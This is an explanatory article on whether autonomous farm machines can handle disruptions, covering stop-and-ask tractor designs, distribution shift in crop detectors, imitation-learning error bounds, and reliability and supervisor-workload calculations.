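# Can AI Systems That Run Farm and Other Physical Work Handle Unexpected Disruptions?

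## How AI runs physical work and what can disrupt it

Autonomous farm machinery does field, barn or greenhouse work with no person at the controls. Tractors have steered themselves along satellite-guided lines since the early 2000s, but a driver stayed in the cab to watch for obstacles and breakdowns. Over the past few years, software trained on camera images has taken over part of that job, and the driver can now leave the cab. Farmers in 47 US states have been able to order a John Deere tractor that tills a field by itself since November 2025, according to Tyler Zima of the dealer RDO Equipment in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026). Other AI systems move plants through nurseries, milk cows and control greenhouses, and in some trials an AI system makes the farm manager's decisions.

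Besides steering, a driver notices and fixes problems such as straw wrapped around a shaft or a loose hose. A disruption is an event like these that the system's normal procedure does not cover, whether or not its designers foresaw it. In unattended operation, nobody is at the machine when a disruption happens, but a remote supervisor may watch one or more machines from a distance or answer their alerts. An intervention is any human action, in the field or by phone, that a machine needs to keep working or to start working again.

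### Controlling, supervising, managing

AI can control one machine, supervise a fleet or manage the whole operation, and these jobs call for different abilities.

The tractor that planted Quint Pottinger's 2,000 acres of row crops in Kentucky in 2026 is an example of controlling a single machine. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes his routine. Around 5:30 a.m., Pottinger sends a text message that wakes the tractor's computer. By 6, he has checked the cameras and started the work, and the tractor plants corn until about midnight. Pottinger decides whether to start, and a driver still sits in the combine at harvest.

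Fleet supervision means collecting reports from many machines and picking out what needs attention. *Machine-learned Tillage Plug Detection In An Autonomous Farming Vehicle* (Sharma, Elcano and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from John Deere's AI subsidiary, Blue River Technology, describes software that does this. It gathers data from vehicles on one or more farms, relates breakdowns to factors such as driving speed, and recommends changes such as slowing down. People share this job with the software. Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* describes the prospect of one person managing several driverless machines.

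An AI manager decides what work gets done and when, but it doesn't necessarily drive any machines. It might postpone planting by two days because of a forecast, order seed, and send a hired worker to look at a pump. *From spreadsheets to AI* (Oitzman, 2026) describes a much more limited system, Deere's conversational assistant, which answers questions from a farm's own historical data and leaves the decisions to the farmer. If a plough jams, freeing it is a problem of machine control, but the jam may also delay tillage by three days, which is a problem for whoever plans the season. Software that handles one of these problems well may be useless for the other.

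### Positioning and sensors

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel time of radio signals from several satellites. Atmospheric delays and small errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits mean an ordinary receiver can be wrong by several metres. Ground stations at precisely known points measure the error and send corrections that reduce it to centimetres. According to the technology site Ubergizmo, the receiver on Deere's tractors updates every 200 milliseconds. A second receiver on the implement, the tool that the tractor pulls, sends the tool's position to the software.

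Corrected positioning keeps a tractor on its line, but the tractor needs cameras or other sensors to detect an obstacle such as a parked pickup. Two cameras mounted a known distance apart record slightly different images, and software computes an object's distance from the difference, much as a person judges depth with two eyes. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and texture, but dust, darkness and glare degrade their images. "If the human eye cannot see it, neither can a stereo camera," Deere's Joe Liefer said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy*. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and it needs no daylight. Radar does the same with radio waves; it produces a coarser picture but works better in dust. Deere started with cameras alone to hold down the cost, while its rival Carbon Robotics combines cameras, lidar and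 radar.

### How stop-and-ask works

Most driverless tractors stop when they detect something they cannot classify, then wait for a person to decide what to do. To start a job on Deere's current system, someone first drives the edge of the field to record its boundary and sets up the turns and route from the cab. They then get out, walk away and start the tractor by swiping on a phone.

That preparation sets part of the operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain"), which are the places, weather, tasks and speeds for which a machine is approved to work by itself. Deere's tractor pulls only certain Deere implements, and Zima told Kramer that it does best in big square fields. The dealer's rule of thumb is to cut off any corner less than about four passes wide and till it by hand. OutRun is a competing kit from PTx Trimble, part of the machinery maker AGCO. Its driverless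 grain cart runs at up to 15 miles per hour on slopes of up to 15 degrees, according to PTx Trimble's *OutRun Retrofit Autonomy Kit*. Narrower limits keep many disruptions away from the machine but leave more of the farm to a driver.

Once the tractor is moving, sixteen cameras on the cab roof cover the full circle around it. A processor evaluates every pixel of every image and classifies the ground ahead as safe or unsafe to drive over. John Deere says this takes about 100 milliseconds, in which time the tractor travels roughly half a metre at its top tillage speed of 12 miles per hour. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* reports that the cameras detect obstacles at 24 metres, up from 16 in the first generation. At top tillage speed, the tractor would reach an obstacle at that distance in four to five seconds. The software runs on the tractor, and Liefer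 explained in DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) that the image processor sends the stop request locally, so the tractor can stop without a phone signal.

How a stopped tractor resumes work depends on why it stopped. Zima told Kramer that a tractor stopped by dust restarts on its own when the air clears. If an object is in its path, the tractor sends five pictures to reviewers at Blue River, who approve its next step. They often route it around the object, and it returns to its line on the far side. If the cameras detect a person or a vehicle, an operator has to come back to the field before the tractor can resume driverless work.

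Matt Krueger, who farms near Grand Forks on the Minnesota–North Dakota border, tried the system in spring 2025 and remembers a slightly different division of labour. In Ag Geek Speak's *Using Autonomous Tractors on the Farm with Matt Krueger*, he said that the first alert went to a Deere team, which could dismiss something like a passing bird. If the alert repeated, it went to his phone, and he had four minutes to choose between stopping and going around. Once, the picture showed only an empty road. Krueger guessed that a car had triggered the alert and told the tractor to go around, but the car had gone and the software had nothing to steer around. The episode was minor, but it shows a weakness in the design, because the remote person has to judge from a few images of a moment that has already passed.

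The first version of Deere's autonomous tractor, from 2022, used six pairs of stereo cameras and put each pixel into one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects and the tractor's own implement. When the tractor stopped for a possible obstacle, several people reviewed the images independently and restarted it if they all agreed that the alarm was false. The process took about 23 seconds, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). If the obstacle was real, the farmer could leave a patch untilled or drive out to move it. The cameras and processors have changed a good deal since then, but the division of work between the tractor and people has changed much less.

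Rival companies give the remote person different powers. AgWeb's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm* explains that OutRun's tillage system stops for an object and sends an alert through an app, where the farmer can override the stop. A company manager told Miller (2025), in *AGCO's Trimble PTx Adds Tillage Capability to Its OutRun Autonomous Technology*, that OutRun also pauses when positioning accuracy drops and stays paused until the operator resumes the job. Carbon Robotics goes further: its own staff watch from a control centre and can drive the tractor remotely past whatever has stopped it, according to AgWeb's *Carbon Robotics adds autonomous tractor solution*. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* gives a coyote and an irrigation pipe as examples of such obstacles.

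A remote driver can get a machine out of more situations than an operator who can only choose between two buttons, but a remote driver's mistake can also do more harm. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, recommends that operators of driverless road vehicles treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk of its own. In all these designs, the machine also needs a working data link to ask for help, though not to stop. Deere supplies a Starlink satellite terminal for fields without coverage, and FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity among the obstacles to adoption in Britain.

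### Where disruptions come from

It helps to sort disruptions by where the trouble starts, because the remedy usually lies there too.

The most routine disruptions come from the surroundings. Zima told Kramer that Deere's tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of the camera view. When the wind is behind it, the tractor drives inside its own dust cloud and keeps stopping and starting until someone changes its heading or takes the wheel. Krueger found that driving slower raised less dust, but he refused to slow down because his planter was waiting for tilled ground. Other disruptions of this kind include standing water, low sun, crops that hide an object, and fields that look unlike the training images, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift.

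Living things are harder to predict. The early Deere tractors stopped for birds and for insects in the headlights at night. Liefer said the company had to train the software to recognize both.

Machine parts wear, loosen and jam. On a chisel plough, the shanks (the vertical legs) can work loose, and the sweeps (the blades at their tips) can come off and stay in the soil. Sharma and colleagues note that these lost sweeps may damage the next vehicle. Planter faults are subtler. Krueger would not leave his planter unattended, because seed sometimes catches in a hose and a row comes up thin. Someone in the cab can climb out and clear the hose, but if the tractor is empty, someone has to travel to the field to do it.

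Software also causes problems. Krueger's tractor sometimes jumped from one planned line to another. Once it stopped mid-field for a reason he could not identify, and he had to drive his pickup out to it, continue tilling from the tractor's cab, and go back for the pickup later.

Signals and power can fail even when the machine itself is working. During the solar storm of May 2024, Krueger saw his planter on the screen jump in front of the tractor and back again while its seed rows switched on and off. He was in the cab, so he could stop. In a greenhouse, a power cut can shut down both the pumps and the computer that controls them.

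The remaining disruptions come from people, who drive past on the road, walk into the field, record a boundary carelessly or leave the phone in another room.

Any of these may be anticipated or novel. A novel failure is a kind of disruption that appears in neither the system's training data nor its written procedures, so it stops being novel once it is added to either. Flocks of birds, for example, were an unexpected problem for Deere's engineers until they added birds to the training images. Willy Pell, then Deere's vice president of autonomy, told Precision Farming Dealer in 2022 that the company had also built an anomaly detector that recognises sky, ground and trees and stops the tractor for anything else. The tractor would therefore stop for a sofa or a crashed drone without needing training images of either.

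This solution is clever, but it covers only what the cameras check. If a sweep breaks off below the surface, for example, no strange object appears in the tractor's path for them to detect. Because of this limit, a large number of working hours is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a presentation published by California's Department of Industrial Relations, Shutske, an agricultural safety researcher, calls hours of operation a start and asks for a record of which situations the machine faced, how its safety functions performed and how close it came to accidents.

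### From carrying on to unnoticed damage

Suppose a driverless tractor is pulling a cultivator through old sunflower stalks at 2 a.m. while the farmer is asleep, and the stalks jam between two shanks. The night can end in five ways, from best to worst.

1. The tractor carries on. The stalks work loose within a few metres, the soil behind is as good as before, and nobody needs to know.
2. It recovers alone. Sensors detect the clog, the tractor lifts the cultivator until the stalks drop out, and it then tills the missed strip again.
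3. It makes a safe stop, one that leaves people, crop and machine unharmed, and asks for help. The farmer wakes, looks at the picture and drives out to pull the stalks free.
4. It stops and no one comes. The phone is on silent or the data link is down, and the tractor stands in the dark until breakfast. If rain arrives at five, the field may be too wet to work for days.
5. It does damage without noticing. The cultivator pushes a growing heap of stalks across the field until morning, and the app reports the acres as done.

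A system must detect a problem before it can respond, or the damage goes unnoticed, and detecting a clog is a separate problem from spotting a pickup. Sharma and colleagues propose counting the streaks that the shanks leave in the soil and comparing the count with the expected number. They add sensors for pulling force and light beams between neighbouring shanks, which a clog would block. When later images show that the clog has gone, the tractor resumes and tills the stretch between where the clog appeared and where it cleared. Pulling force alone can mislead because it also varies with the ground. *System and Method for Detecting Disk Plugging on a Tillage Implement* (2025), another patent application, therefore sets its alarm threshold according to the condition of the field.

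Patent applications describe designs and do not establish that a tractor on sale works this way. When Deere asked Krueger whether its disc implements should have sensors that stop the tractor when debris plugs them, he advised against it because he could check the cameras from his phone. In a field with sunflower stalks that spring, he first adjusted the cultivator from the seat until it stopped plugging, then let the tractor run and kept checking on it. This method requires the farmer to be awake. Carbon Robotics promises that *Carbon Autonomy* will give automatic notice of debris build-up and broken shear bolts, which are designed to snap to protect an implement. A remote operator can then steer the tractor but cannot pull out the stalks.

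Whether AI can handle the clog depends on which outcomes count as success. Pell claimed "a very high degree of safety and performance" for a tractor that stops at objects it has never met, and that is fair by a safety engineer's standard, because a stopped tractor won't run anyone over. A farmer who wanted the field finished by morning would count only the nights when the tilling got done. Zima's standard is somewhere in between, since he doubts that driverless tillage makes much sense if the farmer can't leave the machine for at least two hours. Staffing matters as much as the software, because a halt that causes only a short delay at 2 p.m., with a neighbour in the next field, would lose the night's work at 2 a.m. Tillage can usually wait, but when an irrigation pump shuts itself off in a hot greenhouse, the crop starts to suffer, so the halt is safe only for as long as the plants can go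 without water.

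## Why skills learned in one setting fail in another

The software that runs a machine learns from examples, such as labelled pictures, recordings of a person driving or practice runs in a simulator. It can handle everything that resembles those examples and still fail in the same field a few weeks later, when conditions have changed. How it behaves in unfamiliar conditions largely determines whether the machine carries on, calls for help or does damage unnoticed.

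### Corn in May and corn in August

A machine's sensors deliver an input x, such as an image, for which there is a right answer y, such as the position of the crop row in that image. Distribution shift means that the training examples come from one probability distribution, P(x, y), while the situations the machine meets at work come from a different one, Q(x, y). Training lowers the average error under P, and the usual test, on images held back from the same collection, also measures error under P. The machine's error at work is its error under Q, which can be far higher.

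Suppose a program learns to follow corn rows from pictures taken in May. The seedlings are a hand high and surrounded by bare soil, so "green is crop, brown is path" is a nearly perfect rule, and the program will learn it. By August the leaves cover the path and the whole picture is green. The inputs have changed, although a person would still point to the same rows. The meaning of an input can change too, since a brown strip that was a path in May may be a row of dead plants in August. More pictures from May would not teach the program about either change.

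*Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection* (2018) reports a test of a network trained on about 1,500 images of young sugar beets. The test images came from another part of the same field about ten days later, when the beets were roughly six times larger. Using appearance alone, the network missed more than half of the weeds and scored 69% on F1, a measure that combines how many plants a detector finds with how often it is right. A second version, which looked at five images in a row, scored 92%. It could also learn the spacing between beets, which is set at sowing and does not change as they grow.

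The same experiments show that an ordinary test can overstate how well a network will work in other places or seasons. A plain version of the network scored 97% on held-out images from the Bonn dataset it was trained on, but about 70% on images from Stuttgart and from a later season in Bonn.

Newer detectors have the same trouble. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) tested weed detectors across four sets of images without retraining them. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured average precision, counting a weed as found if the detector's box overlapped the true one by at least half. Most detectors scored in single digits when moved to a different set. A detector trained on soybean fields scored 7.5 on cotton, where one trained on cotton scored 37.4, even though drones had photographed both crops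 from the same height in the same part of Mississippi. The cotton detector did better on soybean, scoring 57.8 where one trained on soybean scored 76.8. A good score on the images a detector was trained for did not predict how much its score would drop on others.

A detector can also perform poorly on images taken at nearly the same time of year as its training images. In *Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts* (2025), a detector trained on images from one 7 August dropped to an F1 of 48% on images from 20 August 2019, because algae had spread and the water level had changed.

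### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers like simulators because a simulated cultivator can jam ten thousand times without damaging any equipment. The simulation-to-reality gap is the performance a system loses when it moves from the simulator into the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) defines this loss as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where π is the policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, and J is the reward the policy collects per run, on average. No simulator is exact, but the loss can still be small if the policy does not depend on the details the simulator gets wrong. The loss can also be large in a good simulator, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits errors in the simulated physics.

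Part of the loss comes from differences between images. In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect the flowers and pods of cowpea plants at two sites in California over two seasons. With only real photographs for training, the flower detector's average precision fell from 76.3 to as low as 50.6 under unfamiliar conditions. Training on artificial images, 1,000 for each task, generated from a three-dimensional plant model, helped somewhat. The team traced the remaining gap to the way a camera forms a picture, not to the contents of the scene. Rendered images have even exposure and lack the sensor noise and compression marks of real photographs.

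Contact between objects is hard to simulate accurately. To save computing time, simulators reduce contact to a few points and friction to a simple formula, while real materials deform, stick and slip. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He considers simulation good enough for robots that fly or walk but notoriously unreliable for robots that handle objects. Tillage poses the same problem on a larger scale, because soil deforms under the tool and its resistance varies with moisture, compaction and old roots, often within one pass.

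Simulators can also misrepresent the machine's own parts. Aljalbout and colleagues write that most simulators treat a motor as if it delivered the commanded force at once, whereas real motors lag, gears have play and a battery's voltage drops under load. Wear changes these properties, so a simulator that matched a new tractor may no longer match it after three seasons.

Engineers can shrink all of these errors by measuring more carefully, but measurement does not help with events that nobody put into the simulator. The solar storm that made Krueger's planter jump across his screen would occur in a simulation only if a programmer had thought to add it. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that data links in simulation are nearly perfect and that developers often add safety mechanisms only to the physical robot. A policy may therefore be deployed without any training on lost messages, or even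 on the robot's own emergency slowdown. AI managers that learn from simulated seasons have a similar problem with pests or price shocks that the crop model omits.

### How one mistake leads to the next

The machine's own actions cause some of the shift. In imitation learning, software learns to copy a person's actions from recordings. A good driver stays close to the line, so the recordings contain few views from half a metre off it. When the software drifts that far, it has few examples to copy, so its next action is likely to be worse.

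In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm this can do.

1. A job takes T decisions. In situations from the person's own driving, the software chooses wrongly with probability ε. A bad step costs at most 1.
2. Until its first mistake, the software stays in situations that the recordings cover. At any given step, the chance that the first mistake happens there is at most ε.
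3. After that mistake, the software may be somewhere the recordings never went, and ε no longer describes its accuracy. In the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of up to T.
4. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most ε × T to the expected cost, and together they add at most εT².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to examples in which the cost does grow this fast. They also give an algorithm, DAgger, that can avoid this growth. The software first learns from the person's recordings. Then it drives, making its own mistakes, and the person supplies the right action for each situation it got into. The software retrains on the recordings and all the corrections so far, and the cycle repeats. If the software ends up with error rate ε in the situations it creates, the extra cost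 is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the first bound gives 100 and the second, with u = 1, gives 0.1, up to constants. The first is so much larger because it allows for a mistake that ruins every step after it. The software has roughly a one in ten chance of making a mistake during the run, and such a mistake costs 500 steps on average, so the expected loss is about 50 steps, within the bound of 100. At 20 decisions per second, 1,000 steps last only 50 seconds. An eight-hour night has 576,000 steps, and at this error rate even well-trained software would make dozens of mistakes before morning. Finishing the field then depends much more on recovering from mistakes than on another decimal place of accuracy.

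Later theorists have disputed how often the worst case arises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can achieve a loss that grows only in proportion to T. Their result requires a consistent expert, a single policy used at every step, and a training objective that scores the probability the software gives to the expert's action instead of counting errors. It also assumes the software can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation worse.

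By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with T even in systems that look harmless. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule this out. Reversing a trailer with a tractor is less forgiving than pulling a cultivator forwards, because a small angle at the hitch keeps growing until someone corrects it. The paper also shows that plain imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough, which in a field would mean recording a driver who wanders off the line and comes back.

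The theorems all compare the software with its teacher under the same conditions. They address only the drift that the machine itself causes, so a machine that imitates its driver perfectly can still fail when a hose bursts if no hose burst during the recordings.

### Remedies and where they stop working

The most common remedy for an inaccurate simulator is to randomise it. Each practice run uses different light, soil friction, implement weight and motor delay, drawn from set ranges, in the hope that the ranges cover conditions in the real field. If the ranges are guesses, they may be wrong. Kamangir and colleagues fitted theirs to data instead. They searched for the changes in exposure, noise and colour that brought the artificial images closest to real ones, measured by how much of one distribution has to move to turn it into the other. With these images and as few as five real ones, their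 detector matched or beat the real-data baseline at a new location. The gains across seasons were smaller. Randomisation also cannot vary something that the simulator does not contain, such as a sweep coming off in the soil.

A controller that adapts on site can handle some of the conditions that randomisation misses. It can compare the motion it commanded with the motion it got, infer that the ground is slippery or the motor slow, and adjust. This works for quantities that the controller's model includes and the sensors reveal. A burst hose may look like slow hydraulics at first, and a controller that compensates for it would only pump out more oil.

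Adapting a camera system to a new field usually means retraining it between jobs, and the results vary widely. Prabhakar and colleagues tried two automatic methods that learn from unlabelled images of the new field. One nearly doubled a soybean detector's score on a set of close-up weed images, from 18.8 to 36.9. The same method lowered a cotton detector's score on soybean from 57.8 to 50.3, and the other lowered it to 42.8. Retraining with 25 images labelled by a person raised scores on both crops, but by very different amounts. The cotton detector's score on soybean rose to 80.0, above the 76.8 of a detector trained on soybean from the start, while the soybean detector's score on cotton rose only from 7.5 to 9.4. A farmer could not know beforehand how well either approach would work in a new field, and no one would be available to label images overnight.

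DAgger addresses compounding error directly by training on recoveries. Its weakness is that its error bound depends on u, which measures how much one wrong action can hurt the rest of the job. This term stays small if the system can undo the action in a few steps, but it grows with the length of the job if the action puts the tractor in a ditch, and DAgger's advantage over plain imitation can then disappear. The method also needs an expert to say what the system should have done in each bad situation, and it collects only the situations that happen to arise. It would be expensive to collect fifty examples of a planter clogging in wet clay, because the planter would have to clog fifty times.

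A newer approach has the machine predict the results of possible actions before it moves. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to steer a small commercial robot between corn rows. A vision network marks where the rows probably are, with a sharp spot when the view is clear and a blur when it is not. A learned world model then predicts how a compressed version of the scene would change under each of several hundred short sequences of steering commands. The robot averages the best sequences, carries out the first command and plans again from the next image. The planner was trained in a simulator among plain coloured cylinders. In real corn, without retraining, the robot crossed an 8.7-metre gap in the row in 14 of 15 runs.

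Planning helped here because the robot could look past a stretch of poor images instead of reacting to each one. But the designers assumed that gaps are short and that the row resumes after them. Rough ground and steering trouble still caused collisions, and a world model trained only on crop rows has no basis for predicting the effect of a fallen irrigation pipe. A machine also needs a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs to identify when its predictions have become unreliable.

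### Would more data and larger models be enough?

Each of these remedies compensates for limited training data. Many people in robotics think it would be better to train the systems on far more data. Their main evidence comes from speech, images and language, where large networks trained on huge collections of data overtook systems that experts had built by hand. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson" in 2019. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are among those who expect a similar approach to give humanoid robots the skills of factory workers, or even surgeons, within a few years.

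The robot company Figure argues that ordinary videos of people at work can supply the training data. A humanoid robot sees from roughly the height of a person and moves in roughly the same way, so it should be able to learn from these videos without costly demonstrations on the robot itself. Tesla has also moved toward learning from video, recording workers who wear five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Large-scale learning has already produced results on physical robots. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel for robust walking on difficult terrain and for drones that beat human champions in races.

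The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots that can take over people's manual work within decades. Investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids when *Fortune* reported on his position in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Brooks's central objection is that video leaves out touch. A person who pulls a wet stalk from between two shanks feels it slip and tightens their grip, but a video of the hand shows neither the slip nor the force. Fortune (2025) reports that a human hand has 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors. Brooks also disputes the history behind the bitter lesson. He argues that speech recognition systems learned from processed rather than raw sound. Engineers first cut the signal into short frames and split it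 into frequency bands, using decades of telephone research on what a listener needs in order to understand speech. On this view, learning succeeded because people had already chosen inputs that held the right information, which pictures of hands lack.

Vision can do more than Brooks's argument suggests. The roboticist Christian Hubicki, whom Brooks quotes, thinks that Tesla's several camera angles probably capture small details such as the positions of finger joints. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson acknowledges that robots now fold towels and T-shirts after hundreds of recorded demonstrations, because a towel needs little force and a camera can see whether the grip is good. But joint positions do not show how much force is applied, and Holson puts the precision of such systems at one to three centimetres. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots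 that compete for the same investment, but that does not weaken his point about touch.

Goldberg's doubt is about how long it would take to collect enough robot data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data. At that rate, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take 100,000 years. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses the same shortage. More robots would shorten the time, and 10,000 of them recording around the clock would need ten years. But the amount of data alone would not settle whether robots can handle disruptions, since ten years of recordings of identical furrows would contain little about blocked hoses.

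Goldberg accepts that Sutton will be right eventually. Until then, he proposes putting robots to work at narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, having people help when they get stuck, and learning from the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. A fleet of tractors that stop and ask for help could collect data the same way, and each request would mark an example worth keeping.

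The evidence so far supports the sceptics on timing but leaves the larger question open. In a long survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law like those seen in language and vision, where performance improves predictably as data and computing power grow. The weed detector results give both sides some support. Training on cotton first and then on the full soybean collection gave a score of 84.9, eight points higher than training on soybean alone, so data from elsewhere helped. But on cotton, the transferred detectors scored only between 35 and 43, even after training on the full local collection.

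In farm work, the argument also depends on the task. Driving a tractor in a field takes little dexterity, and more pictures from more fields should steadily reduce needless stops. Freeing a seed hose takes the kind of dexterity that, by Brooks's argument, more video will not teach.

One test that would help settle the dispute is to run a general model on farms and in a season that contributed nothing to its training, and plot failures per hour against the amount of training data. If failures kept falling at a steady rate with every tenfold increase in data, without local retraining, that would be strong evidence that scale can solve the problem. If the failure rate levelled off, or fell only on farms that had supplied data, that would be evidence against it.

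Researchers could test the value of touch by training two otherwise identical robots, one with force sensing and one with only cameras, on equal numbers of demonstrations and then having each clear jammed implements. If the camera-only robot did as well, Brooks would be wrong about what video leaves out. The best test for unattended work would withhold an entire kind of breakdown from training. If a machine then cleared a kind of jam it had never seen, that would be better evidence that it can work unattended than any number of hours without a breakdown.

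## Rare failures, repair time and the number of machines per supervisor

Training cannot remove every disruption, so a farmer leaving a tractor alone at night needs to know how often it will need a person and how long that person will take to arrive. Reliability engineers have simple formulas for both. The same mathematics shows that even a long trouble-free record proves little about rare events.

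### The chance of an undisturbed night

The mean time between interventions, M, is the average number of working hours from one needed human action to the next. If interventions come at a constant rate, the chance that a machine works for t hours without one is exp(−t/M). A hypothetical tractor with an M of 20 hours would have a 61% chance, or exp(−0.5), of working through a 10-hour night without an intervention. For a 95% chance, it would need an M of about 195 hours. Even then, it would have only a 21% chance of working 30 such nights without an intervention.

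*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the formula from the probability that a single decision causes a failure. Suppose software makes K decisions per hour and each has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The chance of no failure in t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to exp(−Kpt), so M is 1/(Kp). At 20 decisions per second, an M of 20 hours means an average of one failure per 1.44 million decisions.

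The assumption of a constant rate is often wrong for farm work. Bolts loosen and blades wear, so interventions become more frequent the longer a machine runs after a service. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from zero after a service to one intervention per 10 hours at the end of a 100-hour service interval. M is still 20 hours on average, but the chance of a 10-hour night without an intervention falls from 95% for the first night to 39% for the last.

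Bad weather causes interventions to cluster. Suppose that one night in five is wet and brings 2.1 interventions on average, while a dry night brings 0.1. The average is still one intervention per 20 hours of work. About 75% of all nights need no intervention, which is better than the formula predicts, but only 12% of wet nights need none. The season's average is therefore a poor guide to whether a farmer can go to bed on a wet night.

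If a job has 100 steps that fail independently, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failed step ruins the job, then the job succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the job to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. A machine can also improve its results by repairing failures. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it finishes the job 90% of the time.

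### How long a stopped machine waits

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine can work. If R is the average time from a stop to the restart, including the wait for a person, long-run availability is M/(M + R). The illustrative tractor, with an M of 20 hours, is available 99.6% of the time if each stop lasts 5 minutes, but only 71% if each stop lasts 8 hours.

| Mean time between interventions | Restart after 5 minutes | Restart after 1 hour | Restart after 8 hours |
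|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 98.4% | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| 20 hours | 99.6% | 95.2% | 71.4% |
| 195 hours | 99.96% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Availability depends only on the ratio of M to R, so halving the wait raises it as much as doubling the time between stops. A tractor that needs help every 5 hours and gets it in 5 minutes is available more of the time than one that needs help every 195 hours and waits 8 hours for it. With an 8-hour wait, a tractor would need an M of 1,920 hours to reach 99.6% availability. Hiring someone to answer the phone at night may be cheaper than improving the software that much.

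The 71% figure is for a machine scheduled around the clock. If the tractor works a single 10-hour night and nobody comes before morning, the first stop ends the shift, and the tractor works M × (1 − exp(−t/M)), or 7.9 hours, on average. Average availability also doesn't show how long each stop lasts. One 8-hour stop reduces availability as much as 96 stops of 5 minutes, but greenhouse plants would survive the short stops and might not survive the long one.

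R depends largely on where the supervisor is. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, compares four places: the cab of another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office and somewhere off the farm. A supervisor in another cab can respond fastest, but all work in the field may stop while they deal with the problem. The paper reports that a comparison for large grain farms favoured the edge of the field, where the supervisor can also haul supplies and make repairs. R is short in that arrangement, but a person has to stay near the machine, so it saves less labour than one might expect from a driverless tractor. Supervision from off the farm frees the farmer completely, but someone else then has to fix whatever breaks.

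### How many machines one person can supervise

Suppose that 30 machines each call for help every 2 hours and a call takes 3 minutes. The supervisor gets 15 calls an hour, which take 45 minutes, or 75% of the person's time. That leaves some slack, but calls do not arrive evenly spaced. Call centres estimate the chance that a caller has to wait with the Erlang C formula. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to driverless cars:

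P(wait) = W / (S + W), where W = A^N × N / (N! × (N − A)) and S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

N is the number of supervisors and A is the workload, here 0.75 of one person's time. With one supervisor, 75% of calls have to wait, and adding a second reduces that to 20%. The formula slightly overstates waiting for a small fleet, because a machine that is already stopped makes no further calls.

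If all 30 machines call at once, one supervisor needs 90 minutes to answer those calls. Meanwhile, the machines restarted first will begin to call again. If they call at their usual rate, it takes about two and a half hours on average until no machine is waiting.

These figures assume that the supervisor can solve every problem remotely. If one call in ten also needs a 40-minute round trip to pull out stalks or replace a hose, the trips add 60 minutes of work per hour, bringing the supervisor's total to 105 minutes. On a farm, on-site work may therefore limit the size of the fleet long before phone calls do.

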